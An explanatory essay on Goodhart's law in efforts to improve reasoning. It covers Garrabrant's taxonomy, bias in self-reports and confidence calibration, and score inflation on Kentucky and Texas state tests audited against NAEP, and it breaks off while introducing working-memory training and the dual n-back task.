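# Goodhart's law in the training of reasoning, and how to tell whether measured gains are real

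## Why a measure of good thinking can rise when the thinking does not

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people try to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it while studying money-supply statistics, and people have found the same pattern in police clearance rates, factory output and school exams. Attempts to improve how people think are an awkward case because nobody can observe thinking directly, so any improvement has to be inferred from something else.

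The *target* is the ability that training is meant to improve, such as reasoning well about unfamiliar problems. The *proxy* is whatever people measure in its place, such as a test score, a self-rating, or the visible habit of checking one's work. A course in critical thinking might aim for students to weigh evidence fairly on new questions ten years later, but measure this with forty multiple-choice questions at the end of the course. Students who weigh evidence well presumably get more of them right. But the test covers only a small sample of the problems that matter, and a correct answer doesn't show how the student reached it. Some gap between proxy and target remains however carefully the examiners choose the questions.

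The gap is wider for *metacognition*, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. Monitoring includes noticing that a paragraph made no sense, or judging how likely one's answer is to be right. Steering, which psychologists usually call "control", means acting on those judgments by rereading, trying another method, or deciding that the answer will do. An examiner can mark an answer directly, but more or less has to ask the student whether they knew it might be wrong. Researchers who want numbers therefore tend to use stated confidence, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) concentrates on how well confidence matches correctness, answer by answer.

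### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to use the quantity of money as a guide. Each picked the monetary aggregate (a way of adding up cash and deposits) that had moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalled that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns "seemed most extreme" for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on a limited set of observations and no deeper analysis, and never expected people to use it seriously.

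The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities that drew on a chapter Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Strathern's "target" is the proxy, the number people aim at, and not the ability behind it. In her example of an exam, the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less well that result distinguishes between students.

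Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated a similar idea more pessimistically. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably stated it before Goodhart. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His clearest illustration came from Texarkana, in the American South, where contractors gave extra lessons to struggling pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They defended this by saying everyone had agreed that the goal was to raise scores on that test.

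Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart, who worked for a central bank, cannot have meant his law as a case against having targets. A thermostat uses the temperature it measures to control the heating, and the temperature remains a good measure. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox does well to count smallpox infections. On Davies's reading, the law concerns proxies for internal states of complex systems that nobody can observe directly, and its lesson is to aim at the thing one cares about rather than something that seems to go along with it. He would rather call "teaching to the test" "not testing for the outcomes you want".

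Davies seems right about Goodhart, but his advice is hard to follow here. Unlike infections, which health officials can count, good judgement is the kind of hidden internal state he describes. A better test can bring a trainer closer to measuring it, but will never measure it exactly. Goodhart also made a point that the popular wording of his law omits. The authority that sets a target usually wants to have met it, so it may be reluctant to notice that the people below are manipulating the figure. Someone who runs a reasoning course that raises scores is in much the same position.

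### Four ways for a proxy to come loose

"Goodhart's law" covers several failures that call for different checks. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four mechanisms (regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial), as does a later paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. Several can operate at once.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing except noise. Suppose that scores on a reasoning test correlate at 0.6 with real reasoning ability, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Express both in *standard deviations* (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a score of 700 is 2 SD above average. SD units make it possible to compare gains on tests with quite different scales. The score P is then a mixture of ability, T, and everything else, E, which includes luck, sleep and a knack for multiple choice:

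$$P = 0.6\,T + 0.8\,E$$

T and E are unrelated, each with a spread of 1, and the 0.8 gives P a spread of 1 too (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). If everything follows the bell curve, people who scored 2 SD above average on the test are on average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 SD above the mean in ability and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 SD above it in "everything else". In the formula, these contribute 0.72 and 1.28 to the score of 2, so nearly two thirds of their lead on the test came from something other than ability. Only about one in six of them is at least 2 SD above average in reasoning.

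The same thing happens to a school that tries twenty reasoning exercises and keeps the one that produced the highest scores. That exercise is probably better than most of the others, but it was probably also lucky, so next year's class is likely to score lower. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes this as the most benign of the four mechanisms and the hardest to avoid. The option with the highest score is still the best bet, and the only error is to believe the score. The remedy is to choose with one proxy and estimate the gain with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. An *audit test*, a second test of the same target that nobody trained for, works on this principle. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that the regressional case is Goodhart's law at all. The case does fit Goodhart's sentence poorly, since no regularity has collapsed and people have only read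 too much into a high score.

The figure of 1.2 applies only to people *selected* for a high score, so it can't be used for training. If a course *raises* a person's score by 2 SD, we cannot infer from the correlation of 0.6 how her ability changed. The course may have raised T. It may equally have taught test-taking tricks that added 2.5 SD to E, which also raises P by exactly 2 but leaves T unchanged.

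That second possibility is causal Goodhart. Two things are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other because the intervention bypasses whatever links them. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. Similarly, careful thinkers may say "I could be wrong about this" more often than careless ones do, but a course that drills the phrase will teach people to say it without necessarily making them think more carefully.

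Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler example from the classroom. Scores on two tests correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains that general skill, it varies less from student to student, so the correlation probably falls. Scores on both tests may also rise, though the students have learned nothing about either subject. A second test in the same format is therefore a weak check on whether a gain is real.

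In extremal Goodhart, the link between proxy and target is real but holds only over the range in which it was observed. Height helps in basketball, yet the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, students who look for objections to their own conclusions probably reason better than students who never do, but a student trained to keep looking indefinitely may never reach a conclusion. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons for this failure. The original relationship may have been a simplification, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, or a different process may take over beyond some point. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance when training AI systems.

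The adversarial kind needs a second party with its own goals. The Texarkana contractors wanted their fee and found an easier way to earn it than teaching. On a smaller scale, a job applicant who hears that the interviewers prize people who admit mistakes will prepare an appealing mistake to admit. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "Cobra effect" when the incentive itself creates the problem, after a possibly untrue story that a British bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret as a partial defence against human opponents, as teachers have long done with surprise tests.

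### What an observed gain is made of

Suppose a group takes a reasoning test, attends a course, takes the test again and does better. The rise in the average score can have four components:

- real improvement in the target
- test-specific gain
- practice effect and regression to the mean
- a change in how people answer

If an improvement is real, the next question is how far it extends beyond the trained tasks. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks *near transfer* and improvement on dissimilar ones *far transfer*. For someone who has practised spotting bad arguments about diets, spotting the same flaws in arguments about exercise would be near transfer, while choosing a better flat to rent would be far transfer. Few people take a course in thinking just to get better at its exercises, so such courses nearly always promise far transfer.

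A test-specific gain comes from knowing the test and does not carry over to other measures of the target. Students learn how long to spend on each item, or which topics never come up. They can learn some of this without cheating. Researchers use the term *score inflation* for the part of a rise in scores that reflects no rise in what the test is meant to measure. On Kentucky's state tests, score inflation made pupils look as though they had learned more than they had.

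A *practice effect* is a rise in score that comes from having sat the test before. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people measured at an unusually low or high moment to score closer to their average next time, and the formula above shows why. People with very low scores have, on average, a low E, and some of that was bad luck on the day, which there is no reason to expect again. If a programme admits only the lowest scorers, their average score will therefore rise even if the lessons teach them nothing. Campbell had heard rumours of programmes doing this, and of others giving the first test in a way that would keep scores down.

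The usual protection is a *comparison group* of similar people who take both tests but skip the course, ideally with people assigned to the two groups at random. If the trained group gains 0.3 SD and the comparison group gains 0.2, the course accounts for 0.1. Subtracting the comparison group's gain removes the effects of practice and regression to the mean, along with anything people would have learned in that time anyway. It does not remove test-specific gains or changes in how people answer that the course itself produced, because the comparison group never had the lessons. A randomised trial with a single outcome measure can therefore be rigorous and still not show whether the course improved people's thinking.

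### When the trainee supplies the measure

The last of the four components hardly affects an algebra test, because wanting to look good at algebra doesn't help a student solve an equation. But measures of confidence, reflection and open-mindedness rely mostly on what trainees report or display, and trainees can see what looks good. Anyone who has taken a course on open-mindedness knows to choose a high rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the item "I consider evidence that goes against my beliefs".

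People change their answers when the results matter to them. A study of medical-school selection, *Are the results of questionnaires measuring non-cognitive characteristics during the selection procedure for medical school application biased by social desirability?*, compared people who believed their answers were part of an application with people who believed they were helping with research. Scores on every questionnaire differed by small to medium amounts. *Myths and realities* distinguishes this kind of deliberate faking from response bias in general, which also includes unintended distortions. It also cautions that most research on faking comes from hiring, where people have more to gain than in an ordinary classroom.

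Honest self-ratings can also mislead, because people judge themselves by different standards. Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*. Among 206,589 students in 562 Mexican high schools, those with better grades rated themselves higher on grit, meaning perseverance towards long-term goals. But students whose schoolmates had better grades rated themselves lower, after the researchers adjusted for the students' own grades and for differences between schools. In an American district, the effect came from pupils who shared classes with the student, and whose habits the student could therefore see. The researchers found no such bias on a behavioural task, which involves no self-rating.

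Self-ratings of reflectiveness are probably as prone to this bias as self-ratings of grit, although the traits differ. The bias can also hide real improvement. A course that shows students what serious checking looks like may lead them to check more but rate themselves lower, because they now judge themselves by a higher standard. Lira and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why evaluations of American charter schools found gains in grades, test scores and college enrolment but not in self-reported self-regulation.

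Measuring metacognition by questionnaire is also circular. *What Technology Can and Cannot Do to Support Assessment of Non-cognitive Skills* lists lack of insight among the known limitations of questionnaires, and insight into one's own thinking is what a metacognition questionnaire is meant to measure. For example, a person who never notices her mistakes has no reason to report that she misses them.

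Self-reports can still be useful. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* favours questionnaires. *Absence of social desirability bias in the evaluation of chronic disease self-management interventions* found that a wish to look good did not distort before-and-after ratings in health programmes, assuming that a short standard scale correctly identifies people inclined to answer that way. The concern here is with training that itself teaches people which answer is admirable, or what the words on the scale mean, because ratings from before and after the course then no longer measure the same thing.

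Asking people for their confidence in each answer, and then marking the answers, is considerably better than asking them how reflective they are. Fleming and Lau point out that ratings collected answer by answer can separate two different qualities, which a single overall self-rating ("How good is your memory, from 1 to 10?") cannot do. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence. *Discrimination*, which psychologists also call sensitivity or resolution, is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from her wrong ones.

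An example from Fleming and Lau shows how calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. A woman answers 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly. She states 90% confidence in each correct answer and 80% in each wrong one. Her calibration is poor, since her confidence averages 86%, but her discrimination is good, since anyone who saw the ratings could sort her right answers from her wrong ones without error. Suppose she then learns at a lecture on overconfidence that she usually gets about 60% right, and from then on states 60% confidence in every answer. Her calibration becomes perfect, but her confidence no longer helps her decide which answers to look up. A trainer who scored only calibration would record the improvement and miss the loss of discrimination.

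Discrimination is harder to fake, because expressing less confidence in every answer does not improve it. But it varies with accuracy. The same person will seem to have better metacognition on an easy task than on a hard one, and somebody who is purely guessing cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, since she is right only by chance. A course that teaches only the subject can therefore raise a measure of metacognition without improving metacognition itself. Fleming and Lau recommend judging discrimination relative to what a person's accuracy would allow, a ratio they call metacognitive efficiency.

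## State school tests whose scores rose faster than learning

After several American states made maths test scores matter to schools, the scores rose quickly. The same states' pupils typically improved much less on a second test that schools had little reason to prepare for. This happened even though maths tests should be among the more reliable proxies for learning, because school mathematics is much easier to measure than metacognition and states have tested nearly every child in it for decades.

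The second test serves as an audit, since pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on it too. Suppose a state's scores rise over four years by 0.4 SD on its own test and 0.1 SD on the audit. If both tests measure the same mathematics equally well, 0.1 SD of the rise is learning and the other 0.3 SD is score inflation. If the state test covers mathematics that the audit leaves out, part of the 0.3 SD may be learning too. Few researchers deny that such gaps exist, and most of the dispute is about what they consist of.

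### The national assessment as an audit

The usual check on gains in state test scores is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test the US Congress requires. It produces results for states, some large cities and the country, but not for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing a class for it. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that a state's sample for one subject and grade is typically about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools. State results cover reading and maths in grade 4, when most pupils are nine or ten, and grade 8, when most are thirteen or fourteen. They now usually appear every two years.

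NAEP would also be hard to prepare for. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one child could finish in the time. A national panel decides what it covers, and trained administrators give it instead of the class teacher. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) chose NAEP as their benchmark for such reasons in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They acknowledged that it is imperfect. For example, pupils with nothing at stake may not try very hard.

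### Kentucky

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and sanction schools based largely on changes in their scores on a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Many people blamed multiple-choice tests for narrow drilling, so KIRIS also included more complex tasks. Its designers drew partly on NAEP's frameworks, which makes it harder to attribute a gap between scores on the two tests to differences in content.

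Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two sets of scores in a 1998 RAND study. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose a great deal on KIRIS, with no matching rise on NAEP. In maths, Kentucky's fourth and eighth graders improved only about a quarter as much on NAEP as on KIRIS, and pupils in other states made similar NAEP gains without KIRIS. For high-school pupils, the researchers compared KIRIS with the ACT, a college-admissions test. Maths and reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but not on the ACT, and the science gain on the ACT was a fifth of the gain on KIRIS.

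In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues asked Kentucky teachers what had caused the first score gains in their schools. The teachers credited test preparation and familiarity with the test far more than better knowledge or skills.

By 1998, Kentucky's fourth graders were reading significantly better on NAEP than in either 1992 or 1994. Education Week (1999) reported the same of only two other states, Colorado and Connecticut. One possible explanation was that the 1998 sample had left out pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that a researcher had compared the excluded children with similar ones who took the state's reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as they had first appeared. So Kentucky's schools may well have started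 to teach reading better in ways that took several years to show. This doesn't show that the KIRIS gains of 1992 to 1994 were real, but it is a reason not to judge a whole reform by its first two years.

### Texas

The Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) had higher stakes for pupils, who had to pass it to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how officials judged teachers and principals, and in some cases their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions were very similar. By the late 1990s people were calling the rise in scores the "Texas miracle".

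Klein and colleagues compared Texas fourth graders with those four years later, and did the same for eighth-grade maths. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP, the national test, rose by 0.13 SD among white pupils and 0.15 SD among pupils of colour. On TAAS, the state's own test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 SD. Reading also improved nationally, and only white pupils in Texas moved ahead of their counterparts elsewhere, by 0.08 SD.

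In fourth-grade maths, Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD from 1992 to 1996, much more than in the rest of the country. That looks like a real improvement, although TAAS scores rose by much more over an overlapping period. In eighth-grade maths, the state's NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones, while its TAAS gains were again very large. Klein and colleagues also compared the fourth graders of 1992 with the eighth graders of 1996, who were roughly the same cohort. White pupils in Texas gained 56 points on NAEP's maths scale, against 54 nationally. Black pupils gained 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and Hispanic pupils gained slightly less in Texas than nationally.

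The two tests also showed different gaps between Black and white pupils. On NAEP in 1998, the average white fourth grader in Texas scored one SD higher in reading than the average Black fourth grader, a slightly wider gap than four years earlier. The gap on TAAS was about half as large and shrinking. TAAS may have been too easy for some pupils, in which case the strongest had no room to raise their scores and the others caught up in scores but not in skill. Another explanation is that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers at low-performing schools reported more of it.

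RAND's second source of evidence was data it had collected for another project. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS. A few weeks later they took three other tests: a multiple-choice science test and a maths test with written answers, both from the commercial Stanford series, and a hands-on science test in which they did small experiments. The researchers correlated the scores first pupil by pupil, then using each school's average.

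| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Stanford science and Stanford maths | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS maths and Stanford maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS maths and Stanford science | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

School averages on different tests normally correlate more strongly than individual pupils' scores, because chance variation between children cancels out. This was true of the Stanford and hands-on tests, but a school's average in TAAS maths did not help predict its average on another maths test taken within weeks. Something that differed between schools must have affected TAAS scores without affecting the others, and the intensity of test preparation is an obvious candidate. Schools with more children on subsidised lunches also scored much lower on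 the other three tests, but not consistently lower on TAAS. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools in one part of a very large state, and these correlations are not enough to rely on alone.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that it is no surprise when scores rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a more generic one. This is a fair point about any gap between a state test and NAEP. Klein and colleagues respond by asking "how different could 'reading' and 'math' be in Texas" from reading and maths elsewhere.

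Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared individual questions on TAAS and NAEP to find out why scores rose faster on TAAS. NAEP has some questions with written answers and some on which pupils can use calculators or rulers, but these differences did not account for the faster rise. Differences in the skills and formats that the tests covered did account for it among fourth graders, but not among eighth graders, where the gap remains unexplained. We would expect the fourth-grade result if teachers had concentrated on the skills and question types in TAAS, but it doesn't show whether that was a sensible way of following the curriculum or a waste of the children's time.

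### What teachers did to raise scores

Some ways of raising scores are simply good teaching. Teachers can explain things better, give more help to pupils who are behind, or work longer hours, and scores on the state test and the audit should then both rise. The trouble comes from other methods, and Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a way of telling them apart. They treat a test as a collection of "performance elements", which include the topics in it and also incidental features such as the format of the questions. Each element has a test weight, which says how much the score changes when performance on that element changes:

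$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

Here ζ is the score and πᵢ is performance on element i. Each element also has an inference weight, meaning its importance to the conclusion people want to draw from the score, such as "these children are good at maths". Nobody can write these weights down exactly, but scores mislead when teachers work on elements that count for more in the test than in the conclusion.

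One way to raise test scores faster than learning is *reallocation*, which means moving teaching time from untested topics to tested ones. For example, a test might cover four of the ten equally important topics in a maths course. Pupils initially get half the questions right in every topic. Their teachers then spend more time on the four tested topics and less on the other six, so performance rises to 60% in the tested topics and falls to 45% in the rest. The test score rises by ten percentage points, while average performance over the whole course rises by one, from 50% to 51%.

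Pupils in this example have learned more about four topics, and any test of those topics will confirm it. The error is to treat the four as representative of all ten after teachers have begun to focus on them. Moving teaching time to the four can even be an improvement if the neglected topics were not worth much. It can also take time from other subjects, which no maths audit will detect.

Matching a test closely to the curriculum does not prevent inflation, as Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*. Even if every question covers something pupils ought to know, the score will mislead if teachers drop other things pupils ought to know. Koretz used Kentucky as his example in Education Week (2008) because its standards-based test, KIRIS, produced some of the most serious inflation on record.

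*Coaching* means teaching details of the test that matter little to the conclusions people draw from its scores. Koretz and Béguin give an example from a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers, so the book advises pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who does this can answer the test's questions without knowing how to find the third side of most right-angled triangles. Teaching pupils to eliminate wrong answers to multiple-choice questions is also coaching. Tasks with written answers offer only a little protection, because teachers can work from the marking scheme. One teacher told researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

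Reallocation therefore produces some learning, perhaps in place of other learning. Coaching produces little that is useful outside the test, though a small amount may still be fair to pupils. A child who has never seen a multiple-choice question could score below her real ability, and half an hour's practice would make her score more accurate. Cheating, such as giving pupils the answers or correcting their papers afterwards, teaches them nothing about the subject.

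Schools can also raise average scores by changing who takes the test. Klein and colleagues note that holding weak pupils back a year tends to raise the average in each grade, though it lowers the average at each age. They cite evidence that Texas was holding back more pupils and excluding more pupils with disabilities from testing, and that more were dropping out. An audit test may miss this kind of inflation because the same pupils can be absent from both tests, so even the modest NAEP gains in Texas may have somewhat overstated learning.

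### The gap since 2009

Texas and Kentucky attracted attention because their gains were very large, so they don't show how large the problem usually is. Two earlier studies, one of four states in the 1990s and one of 26 states from 2003 to 2005, each found that state scores outpaced NAEP scores by about 0.08 SD every two years. The most recent estimate, by reardon, Ho and Min, is a little over half that.

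They used reading and maths scores for grades 4 and 8 in all fifty states and Washington, DC, from 2009 to 2024. States often change their tests or pass marks, so the researchers kept only periods when the test stayed comparable. They also left out 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. In the remaining 628 pairs of two-year changes, state scores rose by 0.060 SD on average and NAEP scores by 0.014, a gap of about 0.05. Since 2015 the gap has been about the same size, but NAEP scores have fallen by 0.008 SD every two years while state scores have risen by 0.041.

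A gap of 0.05 SD is small in any one period, but if it lasted ten years it would add up to 0.25 SD. That is about the reading advantage that Klein and colleagues cite from a well-known Tennessee study for third graders in small classes over those in large ones. The gap has not been constant, though, and there was none between 2011 and 2013. The model measures the gap but doesn't explain it, and reardon and colleagues say the gap is consistent both with score inflation and with a state test legitimately matching what the state's schools teach.

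States that improve more on their own tests also tend to improve more on NAEP. *Two Watches* reports a correlation between the two trends of 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, but also gives a range "between 0.6 and 0.9". The figures differ because they depend on how much error is assumed in the state trends. The lower ones assume almost none, because nearly every pupil takes the test. But the questions change each year, so the state has to put the scores on a common scale, usually using some questions that appear in both years. If those shared questions happen to be a little easier or harder for this year's pupils, the state's average shifts, however many pupils take the test.

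The effect on the correlation is easy to follow. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their spreads. With the figures since 2015 and no extra error in the state trends, that gives

$$r = \frac{0.00168}{\sqrt{0.00101 \times 0.00746}} \approx 0.61$$

The variance of the state trends is 0.00746. If as much as 0.004 of that is error of this kind, only about 0.0037 is real variation, and the correlation is 0.87. Estimates from another large test suggest that the error is between 0.002 and 0.004, which would put the correlation between 0.70 and 0.87. States rarely publish the figure that would settle how large the error is. The average gap of 0.05 stays almost the same whichever assumption one makes.

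NAEP trends have a different weakness because NAEP tests only a sample of students. The reliability of two-year NAEP trends, meaning the share of the differences between states' measured trends that reflects real differences, is 0.49 since 2009 and only 0.38 since 2015. In the recent period, the typical error in one state's NAEP change was 0.046 SD, nearly as large as the average gap. Even if a state's own scores and its true NAEP trend changed by the same amount, sampling error alone would make NAEP appear to lag by 0.05 SD or more about one time in seven.

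If one state's scores rose by 0.06 SD while NAEP stayed flat, that is very weak evidence that scores rose faster than learning. The average over hundreds of comparisons is much more reliable, because sampling errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. Very large gaps are also convincing, especially when they recur across subjects and grades, as they did in Texas.

An inflated state score can still carry information. The model of reardon and colleagues gives a formula for estimating a state's true NAEP trend from its own test, and with the figures since 2015 it is roughly

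$$\text{NAEP change} \approx -0.008 + 0.22 \times (\text{state change} - 0.041)$$

For a state whose own test scores rose by 0.141 SD, the estimated NAEP gain is about 0.014 SD, a tenth of the announced improvement. The typical error of such estimates is 0.025 SD, smaller than the error in NAEP's own result for a single state. State tests add only a little of this accuracy, because true NAEP trends differ so little between states that assigning every state the average change would already give a typical error of about 0.03 SD. Still, the result shows that a biased measure with little noise can be more useful than an unbiased one with a lot of noise, provided it is heavily discounted and an audit has established the size of the discount.

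### Is the audit to blame, or test security?

Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, argues in Nonpartisan Education Review's *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax test security, not high stakes, causes score inflation. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In the 1980s a physician named John Cannell noticed that American states were reporting above-average scores for their own pupils, and he mainly blamed dishonest educators and loose security. *Teaching to the test*, in the same journal, points out that the tests Cannell examined mostly had no consequences for pupils. About twenty states had high-stakes tests by then, but Cannell analysed only one of these, in Texas, and could not compare most of them with any national benchmark.

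Phelps also says that if high stakes were the cause, inflation should be worse in grades close to a high-stakes exam and in states where more depends on the results, and coaching should raise scores even when nothing else changes. These are reasonable tests of the theory. Phelps does not dispute that inflation happens, and Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review of Koretz's work, calls it real and common.

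His other complaint is that a test with no stakes makes an unreliable benchmark, since pupils may not try hard on it. Klein and colleagues reply that lack of effort should be about the same each year, so it would lower NAEP scores without affecting the trend. Effort could explain a growing gap only if pupils tried less each year on NAEP or harder each year on the state test. Koretz and Béguin agree that motivation matters less for trends than for comparisons at one moment, but they don't rule it out. Pupils could well start trying harder when a state test begins to count towards graduation. Their scores would then rise even if they had learned nothing more, so for some purposes this counts as score inflation anyway.

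The argument about security is harder to dismiss. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating there. But cheating fits poorly with what Kentucky's teachers reported about their own test preparation, and with Jacob's fourth-grade results, because a teacher who corrects answer sheets has no particular reason to favour the skills and formats in which TAAS differs from NAEP. Teachers probably did some cheating and a great deal of coaching, but nobody has established the proportions. The two explanations are only partly rivals, since pressure to raise scores can lead teachers to cheat when poor security allows it. The proportions matter mainly for choosing a remedy, because stricter supervision would stop a teacher from handing out answers but not from drilling 3:4:5 triangles.

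### Unfamiliar questions inside the live test

Koretz and Béguin propose an audit that avoids several of these difficulties. In a *self-monitoring assessment*, examiners put some unfamiliar questions in the high-stakes test itself. Pupils answer them on the same day as the rest of the test and with the same incentive to do well, so low motivation can't explain a poor result. Examiners also don't have to wait for NAEP, which tests only a few grades and not every year.

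Some audit questions cover parts of the curriculum that past tests have left out, and these should reveal reallocation. Others cover familiar content in an unfamiliar style, and should reveal coaching. For example, a question on Pythagoras's theorem might use a triangle whose side lengths are not whole numbers. Style can matter even without deliberate coaching. In research on questions from the GRE, an American graduate-admissions test, people generally found close variants of a maths question easier than questions that used the same mathematics in a different style.

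Audit questions may be harder than the familiar ones, so a lower score on them is not enough to show inflation unless it is compared between schools or between years. If two schools do equally well on the familiar questions and the second does much worse on the unfamiliar ones, the second school's pupils have probably practised the test more than the subject. Koretz and Barron had seen something similar in Kentucky, where KIRIS reused some questions. Schools with large gains tended to have an unusually wide gap between their results on reused and new questions. This suggested that teachers had coached pupils on past papers, though leaked questions could produce the same pattern.

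*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on maths tests in three grades where earlier research had documented inflation. Although the design made inflation hard to detect, the audit questions produced the expected results in many of the trials. The difference in performance between audit and ordinary questions was also related to factors that earlier studies had linked to test preparation. These results are encouraging, but they do not yet give a precise estimate of how much of a score is inflation. Examiners must also keep writing new audit questions, because a question is no longer unfamiliar once it appears in a published test.

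### Later education and earnings

Every audit described so far uses another test. Later outcomes, such as a pupil's salary at twenty-five, offer a different kind of check. They are part of why people want children to do well at school, and schools cannot coach pupils for them.

Deming, Cohodes, Jennings and colleagues followed Texas high-school pupils of the 1990s into adulthood in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). They compared pupils who had attended the same school in different years, when it was under more or less pressure from the state's rating system. Schools at risk of the lowest rating raised their scores on the state exam. Their pupils were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. Pressure to raise scores therefore had lasting benefits for some pupils, even though Texas's gains on its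 own exam looked inflated compared with its NAEP results.

Pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall benefit, and pupils with low scores ended up with less education and lower earnings. Schools under this pressure placed more of these pupils in special education, where their results could be left out of the rating. Perhaps a school near the bottom had to teach its weakest pupils better, while one that was already doing adequately could improve its figures by not counting them. The study cannot show how much of the rise in TAAS scores was learning, because earnings depend on many things besides reading and maths. It does show that something worthwhile can happen even when scores are inflated.

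## Working-memory training and higher scores on intelligence tests

Teachers in Texas and Kentucky knew which test was coming and prepared pupils for it. In studies of working-memory training, people practise one task and then take a test of something else, so the test is already a kind of audit. Psychologists have still argued since 2008 about whether higher scores on that test mean better reasoning, and they have found several ways for scores to rise on a test nobody trained for.

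*Working memory* is the ability to hold information in mind and work on it for a few seconds, as when someone adds up a bill in their head. The target here is *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. The usual proxy is a matrix test, a set of puzzles in which abstract shapes fill all but one cell of a grid according to some rule. The test-taker picks the missing piece from several options.

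People who do well on working-memory tasks tend to do well on matrix tests too. *Enhancing Intelligence* explains this by a shared limit on how many items, or relationships between items, a person can keep active at once. If so, raising the limit should improve performance on both. But Redick, Shipstead and colleagues note in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that working memory and fluid intelligence share only about half their variance, so training could improve the part of working memory unrelated to reasoning.

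### The n-back task and the 2008 study

In the *dual n-back* task, a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice says a letter. A new pair follows every three seconds. When n is 2, the player presses one key if the square is where it was two steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as two steps earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, M, T, M, the third and sixth letters are matches. The fifth may feel like a match, but it isn't one because the previous T came three steps earlier. The player has to remember the last two pairs, compare each new pair with the older one, and then drop the older one.

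The program also adjusts the difficulty. In the version Redick and colleagues used, n went up by one after a block with more than 90% accuracy and down by one after a block with less than 70%. Each session had 20 blocks and took 30 to 40 minutes.

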